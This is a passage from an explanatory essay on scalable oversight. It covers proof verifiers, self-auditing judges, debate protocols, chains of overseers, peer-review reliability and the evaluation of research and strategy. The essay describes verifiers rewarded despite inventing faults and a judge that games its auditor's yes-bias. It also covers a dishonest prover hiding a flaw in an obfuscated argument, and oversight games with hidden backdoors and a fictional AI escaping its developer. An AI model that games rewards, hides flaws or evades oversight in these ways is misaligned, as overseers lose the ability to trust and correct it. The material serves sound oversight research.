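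Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs. If the mathematicians' score for a proof was $s$ and the verifier's was $s'$, the verifier earned

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

The training rewarded the verifier only for the score it gave each proof. A verifier that correctly gave a bad proof a low score could receive full reward even if it invented the faults it listed, which would mislead anyone who relied on the list.

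Shao and colleagues responded by having mathematicians grade the verifier's reports as well, and used those grades to train a second verifier to check whether the faults in a report were real and whether they justified the score. They multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second verifier's grade, so a report with the right score but invented faults received less reward. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, these quality figures came from the second verifier, and the first had just been trained to raise that verifier's grades, so the figures are weaker evidence than new grades from mathematicians would have been.

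This division of labour let Shao and colleagues automate the labelling of proofs. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several independent reports, and the second verifier voted on whether the faults in them were real. The proof received the lowest score given in any report if enough confirmed reports gave that score. If no report contained a real fault, the proof counted as correct. Unclear cases went to human experts or were left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and they write that quality checks found good agreement with the experts.

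They also report that checking a listed fault is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. Recursive reward modeling relies on this assumption about its helpers, and they observed it while building a working system. With a large amount of computation, that system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90, and mathematicians checked its proofs.

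Proofs are a favourable case because a fault usually sits at a particular step, where a second verifier can look for it. Repeated checking helps only if the verifier can sometimes detect the fault. If it has a 20% chance of doing so each time it reads the proof, the chance of missing the fault 64 times in a row, the number of checks the system used in its most thorough search, is less than one in a million. But if the verifier never recognises that kind of fault, all 64 readings will miss it. Automatic labelling would then add the proof to the training data as correct, which would train the next verifier to accept the same fault.

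### A judge that audits itself

*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no human labels in the reward. A judge model decides whether a response meets each criterion in a rubric and explains why. A copy of the judge then audits this reasoning, and the copy's score is the judge's only reward. After every training step, the copy receives the judge's new weights.

In the first design, both the judge and its auditor answered each question with yes or no. Any change that made the judge more inclined to say yes then made the auditor more inclined to say yes too, which raised the reward. Liu and colleagues describe the auditor's score as

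$$S = aU + bB + \varepsilon,$$

where $U$ is the real quality of the judge's reasoning, $B$ is the model's general tendency to say yes, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Training raises $S$ by whichever route is easier. Over about 90 training steps, the reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, while the judge's accuracy on a validation set that people had checked moved only from 72.9% to 73.0%.

Replacing the auditor's yes-or-no answers with a single score from 0 to 4 fixed the problem. The reward then rose from 0.484 to 0.656, and accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.7%. So a model can improve its judging by checking itself, at least for a while, but here the improvement depended on a seemingly minor choice of answer format.

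Even the repaired loop gave worse results if it ran too long. With the main 9-billion-parameter model, the auditor's scores agreed best with human-verified ones at around step 130 and became less reliable afterwards. By step 200, accuracy on a broader set of criteria had fallen from 95.3% to 89.7%. The judge's correlation with human ratings of summaries rose from 0.422 before training to 0.441, then fell to 0.345 by step 200. Accuracy on the hard criteria in the validation set was still rising, so that number alone would not have revealed the decline. A larger model declined much less.

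Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point with a measure that combines the judge's accuracy $A$ and the auditor's average error $e$:

$$V = \frac{A + 2(1 - e)}{3}$$

The auditor's error counts double because training compares pairs of scores, and both can be wrong. Both quantities come from 100 prompts with human-verified labels. The loop therefore still depends on human judgements, but they determine when training stops instead of supplying the reward. Freezing the auditor prevented this drift but produced a much weaker judge, so it was not a good substitute for monitoring.

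### Chains of overseers

*RECURSE* has a model supervise its equal, while recursive reward modeling is meant to supervise systems more capable than the supervisor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how likely such supervision is to succeed when a chain of models covers the distance, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. They had language models play four games between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it:

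- In Mafia, villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge has to pick the right answer after hearing two debaters.
- In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a hidden malicious function in a program.
- In Wargames, the overseer tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping its developer.

They rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is $G$ and its opponent's is $H$, the overseer wins with probability

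$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}.$$

A player 400 Elo points behind wins about one game in eleven. In a chain, every overseer has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the overseers' probabilities of success. They then look for the number of steps that gives the highest overall probability.

Adding steps can make oversight less likely to succeed. Suppose the top system is 400 points above the first trusted overseer in general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point in the game. If neither role has an advantage, a single overseer wins 9% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24% of the time, and both succeed 6% of the time. If the overseer's role gives a 400-point advantage, oversight succeeds 50% of the time with one step, 58% with two and 56% with three. The chain thus helps only when overseeing is easier than escaping oversight,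 much as recursive reward modeling relies on evaluation being easier than generation.

At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates were 9.4% for Wargames, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for Debate. The Debate rate is only slightly above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing. All four rates were lower for stronger opponents.

These figures are projections, since Engels and colleagues ran only single steps and calculated the chains from them. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, but a real supervisor might pass its errors on to the next or catch some of them. Older models such as GPT-4o played the games, with a prompt telling them to be deceptive. A main agent trained with helpers would behave differently in many ways, so the numbers are not forecasts for recursive reward modeling, but they are a reason not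 to assume that several modest steps are safer than one large one.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Judging can fail even when every leaf judgement is easy and people get them all right. Barnes and Christiano (2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains how it arises in a debate where one AI system divides its claim into smaller claims and an opponent chooses which to challenge. A dishonest system can divide an easy question so that its opponent cannot find the false part, even though both can determine that one exists. Such arguments had already appeared unintentionally in experiments by Barnes.

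In the usual example, the main agent claims that a 600-digit number $N$ is prime, when it is in fact the product of two 300-digit primes. The agent supports this claim by stating that no number from 2 up to the square root of $N$ divides it. It splits this range into ten parts, splits each part into ten more, and continues down to single numbers. After about 300 rounds, each leaf judgement is about whether one particular number divides $N$, which anyone with a computer can check immediately.

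Exactly one of those leaves is false. The critic can show within seconds that $N$ is not prime by running a statistical test, but the test doesn't reveal a divisor. So the critic knows that one of the first ten parts contains a false leaf, but not which one. Choosing correctly every time would mean factoring $N$, which is far beyond any known method on existing computers. If the critic guesses, it will almost certainly end at a true leaf, and the judge will side with the main agent.

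In the plan-and-weakness game, a bad plan can therefore survive because the critic cannot name its weakness. Leike replies in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that recursive reward modeling could handle the prime number example, because a helper could explain the statistical test and a person could accept it as evidence. The helper does not have to follow the division the main agent chose.

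Leike takes a deeper version of the problem more seriously. The main agent might have a reliable intuition that $N$ is prime and write code that depends on it, but be unable to give any evidence. If a helper pointed out that the evidence was missing, people would have to throw the code away. This would protect them from an agent that was hiding a bug, but they would also lose the code of an agent whose intuition was right. For such tasks, he writes, people might have to do the work themselves. He thought at the time that this might not matter much in practice, since his team had struggled to find clear cases of models that recognised flaws and failed to report them.

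### Placing the burden of proof on the main agent

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn a similar policy into a formal procedure. A prover divides its claim into smaller claims, as before. The other player, the estimator, states how probable each one is and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches a question for the human judge. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

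For the 600-digit number, the estimator could give each of the ten parts a 90% chance of containing no divisor. To win, the prover must show that one of these estimates is wrong. A prover that doesn't know where the divisor is cannot do this reliably, so hiding the flaw no longer helps it.

The same argument would fail if $N$ really were prime, because it depends on every one of an enormous number of leaves. An estimator can assign each leaf a probability only slightly below 100% and still assign the conclusion a much lower one, and no single estimate is far enough off for the prover to attack. The verdict that needs 25 leaf judgements has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Lowering the probability of each judgement from 100% to 95% lowers the probability of the verdict to 28%.

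Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly affect the main claim. An honest prover needs only one stable argument. To argue that a number is prime, the prover might cite many runs of the statistical test, because doubt about any single run would hardly matter. To argue that a large change to a program works, it might supply enough tests to make that probable even if the estimator rates some of them as unreliable.

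Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover wins when it can find a stable argument made of claims it can settle. Even without stability, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, and needs computing effort comparable to its opponent's. Instability therefore causes the procedure to reject some correct answers, but not to accept false ones. The researchers consider this reasonable for imprecise human judgements, where they would distrust any argument that depends on many uncertain claims fitting together exactly.

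According to the July 2026 version of the paper, the main theorem in an earlier draft had an error because of how it defined stability. The old definition used the probability of one claim given others, while the corrected one uses the probability of each claim by itself.

The result still depends on strong assumptions. It covers yes-or-no questions where the right answer, whichever it is, has a proof that a procedure can check by consulting human judgement. It also assumes that those human judgements are correct and that training leads both players to strategies they could hardly improve on. A question in moral philosophy would fail the proof requirement if nobody could say what would count as a proof.

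## Research papers and findings

The second example in the 2018 paper is the academic researcher task. The main agent runs a series of experiments and writes a research paper. A helper reviews the research paper, checking that the agent carried out the experiments correctly and reported the results accurately, and that the paper is clear, interesting and novel. Leike and colleagues write that producing a stellar paper takes expertise, brilliance and hard work, but that assessing one is "often much easier" and that peer reviewers do it routinely.

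The helper's list covers several kinds of judgement. Suppose a paper claims that a new training method halves the number of false statements a language model makes. The judge has to answer at least four questions:

- Are the steps correct? The code has to do what the paper describes, the reported numbers have to match the output, and any proofs have to hold.
- Is the experiment valid? The test questions might be unrepresentative, or the researchers might have tuned the new method carefully and the old one hardly at all.
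- Is the finding new?
- Is it important?

Every number in the paper can be right even though the experiment provides little evidence about false statements in general, and a valid new result may still not be worth knowing. Peer reviewers answer all four questions at once, and two large experiments have measured how much they agree.

### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, has twice had two committees independently review the same papers. In 2014 its programme chairs randomly chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions for this, as Cortes and Lawrence describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with more papers in 2021 and published the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

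| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but a different committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The reported 2021 disagreement rate is also slightly too low, because it counts 118 papers as agreements when their authors had withdrawn them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of submissions.

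The two committees agreed least about the top papers. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the papers for special presentation at the conference and the other chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both. That is barely better than chance, although the choice also depended on how many people a paper would interest.

To find out how much of a score reviewers share, Cortes and Lawrence split the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ into three parts:

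$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the part of the score on which all reviewers of the paper agree, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer generally is, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. Once scores were corrected for generosity, about half of the remaining variation came from personal opinion.

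Averaging several reviewers should cancel much of this. If personal opinions were independent, the average scores of two three-person committees would have a correlation of

$$\frac{1.28}{1.28 + 1.27/3} \approx 0.75.$$

The actual correlation was 0.55, perhaps because reviewers on the same committee shared opinions that the other committee did not. In the 2021 experiment, the correlation between the committees rose only slightly, from 0.575 for the initial reviews to 0.586 after author replies and discussion among reviewers.

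The 2014 reviewers also answered a question about whether a paper could have a major impact on part of the field. The correlation between committees on this question was only 0.27. It may be lower than the correlation for overall scores partly because reviewers had two options for impact and a ten-point scale for the overall score. Neither experiment collected separate scores for correctness, so they cannot show directly that reviewers agree more about correctness than about importance.

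The 2021 organisers asked the people in charge of the committees why they had disagreed, and received answers about 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, the paper was a borderline case with no real disagreement. Other disputes were about how valuable the contribution was or how serious its limitations were. In others, one committee had found a significant problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work.

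A helper could be most useful for this third group. An incorrect proof is a local flaw, and a reviewer who missed it will usually agree that the proof is wrong once someone points to the faulty line. Showing people the other committee's reasons did much less to settle the remaining disputes. After reading the other reviews, 45% of respondents stood by their own committee's decision and only 7% thought the other committee had been right. Even when both committees knew about a flaw, they could disagree about how much it mattered, and in two cases about whether it was fatal.

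Since agreement does not prove accuracy, Cortes and Lawrence also compared review scores with citation counts seven years later. Among accepted papers, overall scores had essentially no correlation with citations (0.05), and impact scores had a weak one (0.16). Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, the correlation between overall scores and citations was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

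Citations are a poor measure of quality, and correlations tend to be low within a group of papers that all scored well. But Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying strong ones. Flaws are easier to point to than merits, because nothing in a paper shows that its method will still matter in seven years.

They recommend splitting each reviewer's judgement into separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality, with the committee agreeing in advance on how to combine them. This would stop reviewers from weighing the same merits differently, which could account for some of the disagreement, but it would not make anyone better at predicting significance.

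### Replication as thousands of small checks

A much finer division of research already exists for one kind of task, replicating published machine learning papers. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, another major conference. The agent receives a paper and has to write all the code for its experiments without seeing the original code. The researchers then run the agent's code on a fresh machine, so that the agent cannot just type in the published numbers.

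Each paper's rubric is a tree. The top item is whether the submission has reproduced the paper's core contributions. Below it are the individual contributions, and below those are increasingly specific requirements. The division stops when an expert who knows the paper could check an item in under 15 minutes. The rubrics contain 8,316 of these leaf items, or about 416 per paper. Some test whether the code correctly implements a particular step, some whether the step ran, and some whether the result matches the paper. For instance, one result item tests whether removing a certain term from a forecasting method lowered its average accuracy score in every setup.

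Every leaf gets a pass or a fail, and every item above the leaves gets the weighted average of the items under it, which makes this a large-scale example of separable judgement.

Starace and colleagues also built an AI judge, because grading one attempt by hand took experts tens of hours. They compared its leaf judgements with those of human experts using the F1 score, which penalises both wrong passes and wrong fails. The judge scored 0.83 with o3-mini, while random guessing scored 0.49. Grading a submission cost about $66. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over hundreds of leaves, but errors from consistently passing code that only looks right would not.

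Starace and colleagues found that nobody can fully determine whether the code being graded is correct without running it. If a judge could, running it would be unnecessary, because correct code in principle guarantees correct results. The researchers also offer a cheaper version of the test that grades only the code. For the model o1, scores on this version had a correlation of just 0.48 with scores on the full test.

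The scores from the benchmark's release in April 2025 are now only of historical interest. The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were pursuing machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 scored 26.6%.

Replication can be divided this well because the hard judgements have already been made. The published paper gives the expected result of each experiment, so a checker can compare the agent's result with it. The rubric doesn't assess whether the experiments support the paper's conclusions, whether anyone had done them before, or whether they were worth doing, so an agent that perfectly replicated a misguided paper would score 100%.

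The rubrics also depend on people who had done the research. One of the original authors helped write each rubric, which took several weeks per paper, and the authors had to clarify parts of the paper that were too vague to replicate. For new research, someone would have to write the rubric before knowing which experiments the agent would choose. A rubric this specific would dictate the experiments, which dividing only the evaluation was meant to avoid. The alternative is to write a new rubric for each finished paper, which requires someone to work out what could be wrong with research that nobody has done before.

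PaperBench also complicates the claim that assessing research is much easier than doing it. Checking a replication in detail took tens of hours, and producing one takes an expert several days at least. Peer review takes much less time partly because reviewers check far less.

### Judging ideas before anyone tries them

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how well experts judge research ideas before anyone carries them out. In an earlier study, experts had scored ideas for research on language models without knowing which came from other experts and which from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the agent's ideas higher scores.

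For the new study, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one of these ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the agent. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores from 1 to 10:

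| | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Between proposal and finished project, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, these differences could be due to chance. In most cases, an idea's scores as a proposal were only weakly correlated with its scores as a finished project, and for the AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

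Scoring by criteria did not prevent this mistake. The reviewers rated novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness separately, and the AI ideas averaged higher on each, so any weighted sum of those averages would have put the AI ideas first. The reviewers' overall scores also put them first, so judging the proposal as a whole was no better.

The fall in novelty scores is odd, because the proposed methods had not changed. The second group of reviewers may have recognised similarities to earlier work that were hard to see in a proposal. Poor experimental results may also have made the project seem less original, in which case reviewers were not judging the criteria separately. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the fall in effectiveness scores, quoting Si and colleagues as saying that reviewers of finished projects always consider experimental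 outcomes, while reviewers of ideas often speculate.

The agent in the study generated 4,000 starting points per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Nobody had tried any of these ideas, so the tournament selected the ones that looked most promising. The human ideas did not go through this tournament. Si and colleagues did not test whether it caused the gap, but training a main agent on reviewers' opinions of proposals would favor promising-looking ideas much more strongly.

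One remedy is to score ideas by how they turn out, the second method Leike and colleagues suggested for judging a proposed division. Si and colleagues propose training a model to predict those outcomes, in effect a reward model for research ideas. Producing the labels would take a lot of work, since these 43 took about 4,400 hours of research. Reviews of the finished projects took an average of 52.5 minutes each. Assessing research can therefore take around a hundredth of the labour of doing it, but only once the research is finished.

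### Two papers that their judges rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came much closer to the academic researcher task. They gave AI agents the central questions of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was designed for. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to specialised chips for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

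The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for more readable drafts. Both papers still received clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewers mainly faulted the choice and interpretation of the experiments. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, called the methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". The traits the agent studied appeared hand-picked, and one of its measures may have been circular. Viet Nguyen wrote that the other agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Each test might have been done correctly, but together they did not support that conclusion. Both reviewers also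 found the papers very hard to read.

Some scores on individual criteria were less negative. The personas paper received 3 out of 4 for originality, but only 2 for quality and 1 for clarity. New datasets and methods did not make up for experiments that left the question unanswered.

The agents received feedback from an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form, and they also consulted three outside AI reviewing tools. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It also raised many of the points that the human experts later made. For example, it noticed that the personas agent had picked traits unusually favourable to its method, and that the other agent's tests could not rule out all possible signals.

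Kirgis and colleagues found that the AI reviews mixed the most damaging criticisms with many minor ones, and that the agents gave them all similar weight. When a basic objection required a different experiment, the agents instead added caveats and narrowed their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

This makes it harder to use the game in which a critic names a plan's largest weakness. A helper can be good at finding weaknesses and still be bad at saying which is the largest. In recursive reward modeling, though, a person could weigh the weaknesses. Someone as knowledgeable as Africa or Nguyen might need only the list of flaws to reach the right verdict, but they had spent months on the same questions, and most people judging such a paper would not have done that. A helper might also leave out a whole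 category of criticism. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that AI-written reviews focus on technical validity and give too little attention to novelty.

The experiment covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written both, and they had already answered the question in their own way. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues note that reliable AI reviews could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. But both papers deserved rejection, so the AI reviewers may have recognised poor work, or they may reject everything. Nobody trained the agents to satisfy their reviewers, and such training would probably have made the remaining flaws harder to find.

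### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, correctness can be checked separately from almost everything else. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, arranged in 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which researchers gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results also have proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

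A Lean proof meets the strict requirement almost perfectly, because it passes if every step passes. A computer can check a million steps about as reliably as ten, whereas human checks become unreliable over long chains.

People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they care about. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproven, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone accidentally defined "prime" to include all odd numbers, Lean would accept a one-line proof, since any even number $2n$ is the sum of 1 and $2n-1$. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't show anything about primes. Reading the definitions and the final statement takes much less work than reading the proof, though in advanced mathematics it may still take an expert. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped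 researchers* also notes that mathematicians still have to assess a verified result's assumptions and significance.

Proofs without a Lean version depend on human readers to check them. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one affected the other two, and revised 14 more, according to Mint. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae. OpenAI had the same difficulty in February with a smaller set of research problems, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Experts later judged one of those proofs incorrect, although OpenAI had been confident in it, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

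Formal checking does not measure novelty. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that Lean had verified every step of all ten. Mathematicians then found that one of the results was less novel than it first appeared. Scientific American reported that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and a co-author of the 2019 paper described it as "creative and at the same time elementary". The proof was still correct, but mathematicians considered it less of a breakthrough.

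Judgements of importance varied even more. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said a human author of one October result would have received an "instant Fields Medal", the most prestigious prize for mathematicians under 40. Roberts quotes him in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* and describes a profession split between excitement and alarm. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), another mathematician says a senior colleague looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

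These two verdicts are compatible, since one is about a result and the other is about how a different result was written up. Together they show that the value of a true answer to a famous question depends on what other mathematicians can do with it. Twenty-five leading mathematicians had made this point in a September open letter, writing that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, as Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports. The blog post *Slopocalypse* makes the same criticism of the October release, arguing that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems because solutions have usually brought new understanding.

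A reward based only on Lean checks would therefore leave out much of what mathematicians value, just as the chip designer's list left out durability. The main agent would not be rewarded for writing proofs that people can learn from. Some of the October manuscripts look like the product of such a reward, though their style alone does not show how OpenAI trained the model.

### Which judgements can be divided

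The academic researcher task needs all of these judgements, and they differ in how far anyone can divide them:

| Judgement | What helpers can report | What a person still has to decide | Form of evaluation that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of a formal proof | Whether each step is valid | Whether the formal statement means what it should | Separable |
| Replication of a known result | Whether each piece of code and each number is right | Whether the list covers the original paper | Separable |
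| Validity of a new experiment | Flaws in the data, comparisons and reasoning | How much the flaws weaken the conclusion | Assisted overall |
| Novelty | The closest earlier work | How much is left that is new | Assisted overall |
| Clarity | Gaps, undefined terms and confusing passages | Whether the intended readers can follow the argument | Assisted overall |
| Promise of an untried idea, or long-term importance | Related results and past attempts | What will come of the work | Neither, on present evidence |

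Work counts as "separable" here only if someone has already made a complete list of checks for it. Lean's rules guarantee such a list for the steps of a proof, and the original authors provided one for PaperBench. Parts of evaluating an ordinary paper also qualify, such as checking whether its tables match its code's output.

The validity of a new experiment doesn't qualify, because no list covers every way an experiment can mislead. A critic can still raise flaws one at a time, and reviewers recognise many of them. But the evidence that this help would improve verdicts is incomplete. Kirgis and colleagues showed that AI reviewers can find the right flaws, but they did not test whether a less expert person would judge the papers better after reading those reviews.

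Disproving a finding's novelty is easier than confirming it. One earlier paper with the same result is enough to show that the finding is not new, and a person can compare the two papers without help. No single document can show that it is new, so the evaluator has to rely on a helper agent's failure to find earlier work, and the verdict is only as reliable as the helper's search. If earlier work partly overlaps with the finding, the evaluator also has to judge how much credit the new paper deserves.

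Importance is easiest to judge when a field has already agreed that a question matters. Kontorovich could praise an answer immediately because mathematicians had cared about the problem for generations. That agreement is missing when an agent chooses its own question. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model came up with some of its problems itself. The reviewers in the NeurIPS and ideation studies mostly faced questions without such agreement, and their predictions were poor.

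A judge of research could avoid predicting its importance if people chose the questions and the judge scored the main agent only on how well it answered them. This would make the academic researcher task more manageable but would give up part of it. Kirgis and colleagues' agents worked under this arrangement, and the judges still had to decide whether the experiments had answered the question at all, which was their hardest decision.

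## Strategies and long-term plans

A research paper reports completed experiments, so a judge can check much of it straight away. A strategy is a set of choices about what an organisation will and won't do over several years, and most of the evidence about those choices doesn't exist yet when a judge must assess them. Even the eventual result is weak evidence, because luck plays a large part. If good strategies succeed 60% of the time and bad ones 40%, a judge who starts out undecided should be only 60% confident that a strategy was good after seeing it succeed. The organisation also follows just one strategy, so nobody learns what the rejected ones would have achieved.

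### How the choices fit together

A further difficulty is that the value of each choice depends on the others. *What is Strategy?* (Porter, 1996) illustrates this with Southwest Airlines, which flew short, low-fare routes between midsize cities and secondary airports. Southwest could get a plane ready for its next flight in 15 minutes, partly because it served no meals, assigned no seats and transferred no baggage to other airlines. The quick turnarounds let it offer frequent flights with fewer planes. Leaving out meals would not have helped a long-haul airline in the same way. Porter concludes that the competitive value of a single activity cannot be separated from the whole.

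Porter nevertheless suggests smaller questions for examining a strategy. Is each activity consistent with the company's overall position? Could groups of activities reinforce each other more? Could changing one activity make another unnecessary? Helper agents could work on all three, and a person could check some of their answers. For example, a person can easily see why assigned seats would slow boarding. The questions are less useful for estimating how much profit a good fit will bring. Porter also chose his examples after he knew which companies had done well, so they don't show that anyone could have told good strategies from bad ones in advance.

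### Easy to evaluate in a model, hard to find

Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, studied fit with a mathematical model in which a strategy consists of many choices that affect one another's value. A small example shows how such a model behaves. Suppose an airline makes three choices, with these invented annual profits in millions of dollars:

| Service | Airports | Fleet | Profit |
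|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Large hubs | Mixed | 60 |
| Basic | Large hubs | Mixed | 45 |
| Full | Secondary | Mixed | 40 |
| Full | Large hubs | One type of plane | 50 |
| Basic | Secondary | Mixed | 15 |
| Basic | Large hubs | One type of plane | 15 |
| Full | Secondary | One type of plane | 10 |
| Basic | Secondary | One type of plane | 80 |

An airline that starts in the first row earns 60. If three departments each reconsider one choice while the other two choices stay fixed, every change lowers the profit, so all three recommend no change. Reaching the best strategy requires changing all three choices at once. Rivkin calls a position like the first row a local peak, and he found that firms improving their strategies step by step soon get stuck on low peaks.

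Scoring the choices separately leads to the same mistake. The four strategies with full service earn 40 on average, and the four with basic service earn 38.75. Large hubs and a mixed fleet also have better averages than their alternatives. Someone who adds up these scores will therefore choose the first row.

Copying a successful rival is risky too. In the table, an airline that copies two of the best strategy's three choices and keeps one of its own earns 10 or 15, far less than the 60 it earned before. Porter points out that if a competitor has a 90% chance of matching each activity, its chance of matching four is only 66%. If the airline has a 90% chance of carrying out each of the three changes, its expected profit is about 63, barely more than it already earns. A judge evaluating a plan therefore has to consider what happens if the organisation carries out only part of it.

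With three choices, anyone can compare all eight rows. Rivkin proved that finding the best strategy becomes intractable as the choices and their interactions multiply, in the same technical sense as finding a round trip through many towns. Evaluating a given strategy is much easier. One common way to write a model of this kind is

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i(x_i,\ \text{the } K \text{ other choices that affect choice } i),$$

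where $c_i$ is the contribution of choice $i$. With 30 yes-or-no choices, each affected by five others, there are over a billion possible strategies. To evaluate one of them, a judge looks up 30 contributions and averages them. The judgement is separable, as long as each partial judgement considers a choice together with the five that affect it. Dividing the evaluation therefore works in the model even though dividing the search fails.

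Real judges don't have the function $V$. In this example they would need 64 values for each choice, or 1,920 in all, and nobody has measured them. If every choice affected every other, each choice would need more than a billion values. A judge has to estimate a strategy's payoff from experience with other strategies, but changing a single choice can cut the profit from 80 to 10, as the table shows.

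### Objecting to a plan

A judge may not need to estimate a plan's whole payoff if a critic can point out one false assumption that would make the plan fail. Porter describes such a plan by Continental Airlines, a full-service airline that wanted to compete with Southwest by offering a cheap service called Continental Lite on some routes while keeping full service on the others.

A critic might have said that the plan's largest weakness was how much the two services shared. Lite would use some of the same congested airports, travel agents and frequent-flier programme as the full service, so cutting costs for one could damage the other. A judge who knows little about airlines may find this plausible without knowing how serious it is. A helper could then divide the objection into questions about events that people will be able to observe:

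- Will at least 80% of Lite's planes be ready to leave within 20 minutes of arriving, in the first three months?
- If Continental cuts commissions on all its flights, will travel agents sell at least 5% fewer full-service tickets within six months?
- If it cuts frequent-flier rewards, will business travellers fly with it less often in the first year?

Continental Lite did have these problems, although the thresholds are invented. According to Porter, Lite's planes left congested hubs late or waited at the gate for baggage transfers, and late flights and cancellations drew a thousand complaints a day. Continental could not afford standard commissions and frequent-flier rewards on cheap tickets, so it reduced both across the whole airline, which angered travel agents and full-service customers. Continental lost hundreds of millions of dollars. This objection is easier to think of now than it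 would have been when the airline was planning the service.

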